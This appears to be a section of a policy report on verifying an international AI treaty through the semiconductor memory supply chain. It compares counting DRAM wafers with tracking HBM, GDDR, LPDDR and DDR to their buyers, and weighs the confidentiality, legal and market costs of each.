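Nuclear inspectors learned that requiring notice can be nearly useless if the deadline is late. The IAEA originally let states wait to hand over a new plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. In 1992 the agency's board asked for designs as soon as a government decided to build. Iran accepted the 1992 rule in 2003 but went back to the 180-day rule in 2007. When it disclosed its underground enrichment plant at Fordow in 2009, it argued that it had given more notice than the 180-day rule required.

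For DRAM, companies could give notice when they buy a plant for conversion or order the equipment, whichever comes first. They could give notice again 90 days before the first DRAM wafer, so that inspectors could list the tools and set a capacity figure. The same rule would have to cover end fabs, which start no wafers.

Companies would rarely lose much time over this. Micron announced its purchase at Tongluo about a year and a half before it expected meaningful output, and new equipment can take as long to arrive. But if a finished line for 50,000 wafers a month had to wait three months for inspectors, its owner would lose 150,000 wafers of output. Inspectors should therefore visit while engineers are still installing the tools.

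Secrecy would be the larger burden. A notice would reveal a company's plans long before its competitors could otherwise learn of them, so the treaty body would need to keep it as confidential as monthly wafer starts. A leak could also add to existing suspicions of collusion. In June 2026, buyers sued SK hynix and two other memory makers in California, alleging that they had restricted the supply of conventional DRAM, partly by moving capacity to HBM. SK hynix intends to fight the case.

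Some of the information is already public. TrendForce reports that environmental filings showed YMTC planned a total capacity of about 300,000 wafers a month. That matches the later figures for its first three fabs. Inspectors could collect such filings easily, but a wafer total wouldn't show how much of a plant's capacity its owner intended for DRAM.

Requiring advance notice every time a fab moves wafers between DDR5 and HBM would make little sense. Companies can change their plans for new wafers within days, and the cap applies to the total regardless of type. Requiring companies to report these changes afterwards would be easier to follow, but it would be a modest form of type tracking.

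#### A wider register

An owner who converts a fab to DRAM in secret won't give notice, so inspectors also need some access to plants that are not supposed to make DRAM. Perhaps 200 fabs worldwide process 300 mm wafers, compared with the few dozen that make DRAM.

Inspectors could manage the extra visits. If they visited 40 DRAM fabs once a month, they would make 480 visits a year. Visiting another 160 fabs once a year would increase the total by a third, to 640. These yearly visits could be simple, since inspectors would not need to count the flash or processor wafers. They could choose finished wafers at random and have a laboratory cut them open to look for the dense rows of capacitors found in DRAM but not in flash.

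With yearly visits, however, a flash fab that converted one hall the day after inspectors left could be producing DRAM months before they returned. Short-notice visits would reduce this risk, as would a register of lithography tools that covered every kind of fab. A flash plant that suddenly received 20 immersion tools would deserve a visit even if its owner had reported no conversion.

Political objections would probably be a bigger obstacle than the expense of the visits. Processor makers would have to admit inspectors under a treaty about memory, and some of their fabs are in countries that make no DRAM. Those governments might ask what they gained by joining. Negotiators could start with flash fabs, where conversion is easiest, and ask processor fabs only for notice and equipment records. A company could still convert a processor fab, as Micron is doing at Tongluo, but inspectors might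 notice when the new tools arrived.

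## Choosing between wafer counts and tracking by memory type

Inspectors who count wafers learn how much DRAM a country makes and could make, but not who ends up with it. To find that out, they would have to follow the chips from the fab through test and packaging plants to a buyer. This is practical for HBM and much harder for GDDR, LPDDR and DDR.

### How type tracking would work

A fab would first register its mask sets and declare what type of memory each one makes. Masks normally carry barcodes, and the fab's software records which mask a lithography tool used on which wafers. Inspectors could therefore assign a wafer carrier to a product within days, as soon as the fab had patterned the first layer. They would be relying on the fab's label at that stage, but they could check it without looking at the masks by noting the numbers of some carriers, waiting about three months and examining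 the finished chips.

Finished chips are harder to mislabel. HBM wafers stand out when the manufacturer etches deep holes for the vertical connections. The other types become recognisable during wafer testing, because the test equipment has to match the position of each die's contacts. After packaging, inspectors can tell the types apart by the number and layout of the contacts on the outside. A laboratory can also identify a chip's manufacturer and process node. TechInsights' *SK Hynix D1a EUV 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM Transistor Characteristics* describes a chip that analysts traced to SK hynix and its 1a node. The chip came from a TeamGroup memory module for desktop PCs.

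Inspectors would then follow each shipment to a declared user. For AI chips, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a registry in which data centre operators list the chips they own and where each one is, and inspectors check on site that a random sample of them is there. A memory registry could work the same way. The memory maker would enter the serial number of each HBM stack, and the packaging plant would record which accelerator it went into. After that, inspectors would only need to track the accelerator.

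| Type | Recognisable from the fab's records | Recognisable from the product | Typical buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | First patterned layer | Vertical connections | A few accelerator makers |
| GDDR | First patterned layer | Wafer test | Graphics card makers, then shops |
| LPDDR | First patterned layer | Wafer test | Phone, laptop and car makers, some accelerator makers |
| DDR | First patterned layer | Wafer test | Module makers, PC and server makers |

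HBM is the easiest memory type to track because so few companies make or buy it. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron control 97 percent of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers. Micron had only six HBM customers in 2025, according to Futurum's *Micron Q4 FY 2025 Earnings Top Estimates on DRAM and HBM Strength*. It finished allocating its 2026 HBM supply in the last quarter of 2025, according to S&P Global (2026), so inspectors could have compared each delivery with an existing contract.

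American export rules already track HBM to some extent. According to CSIS, they allow sales of older HBM to China only if the maker sells directly to an end user who does not use it for AI. A treaty could require direct sales for all HBM.

The same rules define advanced HBM by its bandwidth divided by area, with a threshold of 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack of about 110 mm² reaches 7.4 GB/s per square millimetre. A GDDR7 chip delivers 128 GB/s from a package of about 170 mm², or roughly 0.8 GB/s per square millimetre, so negotiators would have to lower the threshold by about three quarters to cover GDDR7.

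The other types reach many more buyers. Micron has signed 16 five-year supply agreements with customers that include four large cloud companies and nine smaller automotive suppliers, according to Fortune (2026). These contracts commit customers to fixed volumes, so they would be useful to inspectors. But much DRAM goes through module makers such as TeamGroup, which sell to shops and PC builders. Inspectors could easily identify an LPDDR chip but still not know whether it was going into a phone or one of Qualcomm's accelerators.

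*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates how ready monitoring methods are. It identifies no technical hurdles to tracking AI chips through manufacturers and distributors, but describes fab inspections as likely to need significant work. Its lowest rating is for monitoring consumer hardware, for which no working prototypes exist. By these ratings, HBM tracking is easier to start than wafer counting, but tracking GDDR or LPDDR into consumer products is harder than either.

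### Four cases

The table compares counting wafers with tracking all four memory types. It assumes that inspectors counting wafers have the suppliers' records and a register of tools, and that inspectors tracking memory types can visit packaging plants and buyers. The times and errors are rough estimates based on the earlier examples.

| Case | Wafer counting | Type tracking |
|---|---|---|
| A fab under-reports its output | Detects it in about four months, if the gap exceeds 400 to 3,800 wafers a month | Detects it only if the extra chips pass through a monitored plant |
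| A registered fab sends GDDR to an undeclared cluster | Never detects it | May detect it within months, if the diversion is larger than ordinary gaps in the records |
| A state builds a fab in secret | May detect a large fab before production starts, but could miss a small one for years | Detects it only if the chips turn up, perhaps years later |
| A state expands openly before leaving | Detects it a year or more before production | Detects new HBM stacking lines, but not more capacity for other types |

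If a fab starts 107,000 wafers a month but reports 100,000, the gap over a quarter is 21,000 wafers. That is well above the smallest diversion a wafer balance could reliably detect, even with a measurement error of 1 percent. Inspectors would need the quarter's records and a few weeks to check them.

Type tracking would be less reliable here. A manufacturer that declares 10,000 HBM wafers a month should get about 275,000 working 12-high stacks from them at a combined yield of 60 percent. If it secretly starts 11,000, it gets 302,500. Inspectors who thought the yield could be 50 to 70 percent would expect between 229,000 and 321,000 stacks, so the higher total would not look suspicious. They could still register every stack if they watched the packaging line. To keep the extra stacks unregistered, the manufacturer would have to send the hidden wafers to a packaging line that inspectors did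 not know about.

The GDDR case is the reverse. A cluster of 10,000 of the hypothetical 96 GB graphics cards used earlier would need only about 400 wafers. The registered fab reports those wafers correctly, so a wafer count would show no discrepancy.

With type tracking, inspectors could visit the graphics card maker named on the invoices and compare the chips it received with the cards it shipped. They would have a strong case if it had received 320,000 chips and shipped no cards. But a fab that makes 10,000 GDDR wafers a month ships about 95 million chips a year, and the cluster uses a third of 1 percent of them. Returns, breakages and bad bookkeeping could easily account for a gap that size. The state could also buy finished graphics cards in shops, which don't ask buyers for a registry number.

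Neither method is good at finding a secret fab, but a wafer-counting treaty gives inspectors a reason to collect toolmakers' and wafer suppliers' records, which could reveal a fab before it starts production. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that tracking key components such as EUV machines could prevent covert chip production for years. That seems plausible for advanced processors but less so for DRAM, since CXMT makes it without EUV.

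If inspectors missed a secret fab with Micron's level of technology and 15,000 wafer starts a month, it could supply memory for about 620,000 Rubin-type accelerators a year. Inspectors tracking memory by type might notice an HBM stack with no entry in the registry, but only if they found the accelerator. *Mechanisms* warns that lost AI chips are hard to find because, from a distance, they look like any other computer hardware.

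Wafer counting has its clearest advantage against open expansion, provided the treaty caps capacity. A country adding 100,000 DRAM wafers a month would need a new cleanroom and, in the earlier example of a fab without EUV, about 20 immersion tools. Inspectors might disagree about the exact capacity but could hardly miss the expansion. Under a treaty that only tracked HBM, the country could build the same fab for DDR5 without breaking any rule. After leaving the treaty, it could supply LPDDR for accelerators within months. To make HBM, it would also need stacking lines, which inspectors tracking memory by type would have seen under construction.

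### What companies would have to reveal

For wafer counting, a company would have to disclose its wafer starts, capacity, tools, scrap and purchases of blank wafers. For tracking by type, it would also have to disclose its product mix, its customers and how much each one buys. Inspectors could also calculate the stacking yield by comparing the dies going into a stacking line with the finished stacks coming out.

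#### The American request of 2021

The US government learned which of these facts chipmakers are most reluctant to share when it questioned the industry in September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) had 13 questions for chip producers and their suppliers and another 13 for chip users. The bureau asked producers to list each product's top three customers and their shares of sales, along with stocks, production times, spare capacity and expansion plans. It did not ask about yields. Companies could mark answers as confidential, and the bureau promised not to publish those.

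Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which could have compelled answers. Samsung and SK hynix were worried. *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data* (Lee and Yang, 2021) cites an unnamed source who said memory makers had more to lose than companies that make chips to order, because one memory design goes into many devices. A customer who knew a memory maker's inventory and prices could more easily use a rival supplier as leverage in negotiations. An analyst said that giving the US government information about Chinese customers carried geopolitical risks.

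Both companies answered by the November deadline but did not name their customers. According to Kim, Kim and Jung, in *Samsung and SK Ultimately Submit Semiconductor Data*, Samsung also withheld its inventory levels and marked its whole submission confidential, while SK hynix reported inventory by broad category, such as chips for computers. Samsung told BNN Bloomberg that its contracts prevented it from naming customers and that it had consulted the Commerce Department before submitting.

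The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* summarizes more than 150 responses, mainly as medians and general findings. For the chips that were hardest to get, buyers' median stocks fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. The main bottleneck was wafer production capacity. The department also noted that chip users did not always know where their chips came from.

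This is mildly encouraging for wafer counting, since governments could draw useful conclusions about capacity without customers' names. Type tracking would depend on the information that Samsung and SK hynix withheld. But reporting under a treaty would be compulsory, and a company couldn't easily refuse by citing its contracts. Expansion plans were also among the more sensitive items in 2021, so a capacity register would meet some resistance too.

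#### Korean law

South Korea restricts the transfer of "national core technologies", which could seriously harm its security or economy if leaked abroad. Samsung's *Semiconductor Technology Security* lists ten for chips, including the design and processing of DRAM of the 30-nanometre class or smaller, and the 3D assembly and testing of DRAM. The list therefore covers both modern DRAM production and HBM stacking.

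CSET's *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023), an English translation of the law, shows how this could affect inspectors. Under Article 11, a company that developed core technology with government research money needs the industry minister's approval to transfer it to a foreign company. Without such funding, the company must report the transfer in advance, and the minister can still stop it. Article 9-2 generally forbids public bodies to disclose information about core technology unless disclosure is unlikely to harm national security or the economy.

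In December 2024, South Korea's parliament raised the maximum fine for leaking core technology abroad from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won (about $4.4 million), according to Chambers. The amended law also covers people with contractual access to protected technology who take it out of a designated place without permission. Foreign inspectors would want a clear exemption before they took notes out of a Korean fab.

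Mask patterns and stacking methods clearly fall under these rules. A monthly wafer total is less obviously a technology, but Korean judges have treated production figures as sensitive. Sick workers wanted reports on chemical hazards in Samsung's fabs as evidence for compensation claims, but in 2020 an appeal court let Samsung withhold them. The judges thought readers could infer production capacity and changes in output from the reports, according to Lee's *Samsung Electronics Work Environment Report Is a Trade Secret*. Asia Economy's *Supreme Court Partially Rules in Favor of Banollim's Lawsuit* reports that the Supreme Court later upheld a ruling partly in favour of a workers' group that sought such reports.

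Both cases concerned public disclosure, whereas a treaty body could keep its data confidential. South Korea would probably still need to pass a law allowing the inspections.

#### Instruments that report only totals

A sealed counter at the fab's entrance could record each blank wafer and report one number a month, without revealing anything about yields or customers to the inspectors. But both sides would have to trust the counter. *Mechanisms* raises this problem for security hardware on AI chips, where one government might suspect another of adding a hidden way to alter the results. A wafer counter is much simpler, so each side could build one and install it next to the other's.

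The fab's detailed records could stay on its own computers. Each day the fab would give inspectors a short code calculated from that day's records, and any later change to the records would produce a different code. Inspectors could then ask to see a few entries at random and use the code to check that the fab had not changed them. This would keep most of the records confidential, but it would not prove that the fab had recorded every wafer, so inspectors would still need to check the counters and the suppliers' deliveries.

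Even a total wafer count can reveal a company's yield if competitors see it. Suppose a company starts 300,000 wafers in a quarter, all on one node and all for the same DDR5 chip, and later sells 900,000 TB of memory from them. A competitor can open a chip, measure the die and work out that a defect-free wafer would hold 3.5 TB. The company got 3.0 TB per wafer, so its yield is about 86 percent. Real product mixes would make this calculation harder, but competitors could still narrow the range of possible yields.

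Publishing only national totals would not keep each company's output confidential in South Korea. Samsung and SK hynix make nearly all of the country's DRAM, so each could subtract its own figure from the total and find the other's. The treaty body should publish only whether each country kept to its limit.

Customers' names are harder to protect because inspectors track memory by type to find out who has it. Sellers and buyers could each report their shipments in coded form, and a computer could flag only the shipments on which their reports disagreed. Inspectors would then see few names, but they would miss a sale that neither side reported.

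### The burden on ordinary buyers

Memory is already expensive for buyers outside the AI industry. CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* cites estimates that data centres will take 50 to 70 percent of the memory chips produced in 2026. DRAM accounts for up to 30 percent of the input costs of phones and laptops. Dell expected to raise PC prices by 15 to 20 percent, and Ericsson reported higher costs for its mobile network equipment. Carmakers have particular trouble switching suppliers because they take a long time to approve new parts. S&P Global predicted in December 2025 that DRAM for vehicles could double in price by the end of 2027, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions* (2026).

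A wafer cap could make this worse. The next table uses the earlier estimates that world capacity is 2.2 million DRAM wafer starts a month now and will be 2.47 million at the end of 2027, with HBM's share rising from 20 to 30 percent. It assumes that memory per wafer grows by 14 percent in that year and that fabs run at full capacity. "Other DRAM" means all DRAM except HBM.

| Limit | HBM wafers a month, end of 2027 | Wafers a month for other DRAM | Change in the supply of other DRAM |
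|---|---|---|---|
| None | 741,000 | 1,729,000 | +12 percent |
| Total frozen at 2.2 million | 741,000 | 1,459,000 | −5 percent |
| Total frozen, HBM frozen at 440,000 | 440,000 | 1,760,000 | +14 percent |
| HBM frozen at 440,000, no limit on the total | 440,000 | 2,030,000 | +31 percent |

If HBM kept growing under a frozen total, other buyers would have 5 percent less memory at the end of 2027 than they have now, while demand kept rising. Freezing HBM as well would prevent that drop. With a limit on HBM alone, other buyers would probably be better off than with no treaty, although some of the extra chips would go into AI servers or accelerators that use LPDDR.

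In a letter to four US cabinet secretaries on 1 July, *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026), the trade association SEMI argued against interventions in the memory market that "distort pricing or capacity decisions". It asked for tax credits, lighter regulation and faster permits so that its members could build more fabs. The letter lists cars, household appliances, defence and aerospace among the sectors that the shortage affects.

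SEMI was writing about the shortage, not an AI treaty, but a wafer cap is plainly the kind of measure it opposes. It has a strong financial interest in opposing one. Its members include Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and their equipment suppliers, and it expects spending on DRAM equipment to reach $37 billion in 2026. Toolmakers would lose much of this business if fabs could no longer expand. The memory makers' interest is more mixed because, as CSIS points out, they and their shareholders profit from the shortage. A cap would stop both them and their competitors from growing, and prices might stay high for years.

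The warning is still worth taking seriously because the arithmetic doesn't depend on SEMI. Negotiators could set the cap above present capacity to leave room for fabs already under construction, or they could reserve part of the allowance for phones, cars and PCs. But a reserve would require tracking memory by type again, and the companies the treaty was meant to protect would have to do most of the paperwork.

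Type tracking can also burden these companies, depending on which types it covers. Tracking only HBM would not affect phone makers. If tracking covered LPDDR, each phone maker would have to account for its memory purchases, and the threshold would be difficult to set. The draft treaty's limit for a monitored cluster, 1,280 GB, is about as much memory as 107 phones with 12 GB each.

### The case for using only one method

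Supporters of wafer counting could say that a treaty may have to last for decades, and nobody knows what type of memory AI accelerators will use by then. With a wafer count, negotiators would not have to define each new type of memory or ask companies for their customer lists. Inspectors would also notice if a government built up spare capacity, which is probably the most dangerous thing it could do without violating a treaty that only tracked HBM.

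A cap on total DRAM wafers would hardly limit AI. HBM uses about a fifth of the world's DRAM wafers, so under a flat cap its production could grow almost fivefold before wafers ran out, if manufacturers could stack that much. AI companies could also outbid almost everyone else for wafers, and CSIS observes that higher memory prices are not a binding constraint for the largest technology firms. A cap low enough to hold back AI would therefore leave phone and car makers short of memory long before it affected the companies the treaty targets.

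The best argument for tracking HBM alone is that it targets the memory that matters most today. Few companies handle HBM, and inspectors could start with existing contracts and serial numbers. A secret project would have to use slower memory, and laptop buyers would not be affected.

That argument is persuasive for a treaty that lasts two or three years. Over a longer period, designers could build better accelerators around other types of memory, and a country could openly add DDR5 capacity to convert later. Inspectors could extend tracking to LPDDR and GDDR, but they would then have to follow chips into more than a billion phones a year, and the method would lose most of its simplicity.

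### Combining the methods

A treaty could combine the two approaches by counting wafers at all DRAM fabs, tracking HBM from the fab to the data centre, and requiring mask-set declarations for all other DRAM. Each month, a fab would report how many wafers it had started with each registered mask set, identifying the set only as DDR, LPDDR or GDDR. Inspectors would check these labels against a random sample of finished chips. They would not see the mask patterns or customers' names.

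In the four cases, this design would catch under-reporting and open expansion as well as wafer counting does, and would add a warning when a fab's product mix changed. If GDDR production rose from 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month while sales of graphics cards stayed flat, inspectors would have good reason to ask who was buying the memory. They would not notice 400 wafers diverted from a fab that was already making GDDR. The design would also hardly improve the chance of finding a small secret fab.

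Inspectors could reduce the GDDR gap by having companies that buy AI processors or build accelerators report all the memory they purchase, including LPDDR and GDDR. There are few enough of these companies for inspectors to visit them all, and phone makers would be exempt as long as they built no accelerators. Every accelerator also needs a processor, and a treaty on AI hardware would presumably monitor the fabs that make these processors. However, a state could still use ordinary graphics cards, whose processors might fall outside the treaty.

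A lighter combination would track HBM and keep a register of fabs and tools without counting wafers each month. If the treaty capped only capacity, a fab that under-reported its output would not break the main rule, so inspectors would not need the wafer balance or the records on scrap and test wafers. They would rely heavily on tool counts, which give only a loose upper limit on what a fab can make. This design would suit governments that mainly fear a sudden expansion and don't need to know exactly how much memory exists.

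Negotiators could also agree to start detailed tracking of GDDR and LPDDR only if declarations showed an unusual increase. The threshold would be hard to set, because a sensitive one would have flagged the price-driven shifts of 2026 as a possible violation.

The full combination seems the best of these designs for a long treaty, and its parts don't have to start together. HBM tracking could begin first because so few companies are involved. The fab and tool register could follow, then the wafer balance once inspectors and each fab had agreed how to count test wafers.

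Inspectors should record existing stocks of HBM before any limit takes effect. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), as cited in The Decoder, reports that Chinese companies stockpiled 13 million HBM stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung. Samsung reportedly shipped 7 million of these in the month between the announcement of American controls in December 2024 and their start. At eight stacks each, that month's shipments were enough for 875,000 accelerators. A treaty that took longer to negotiate would give buyers more time to stockpile, so governments should agree to declare HBM shipments from the day talks begin.
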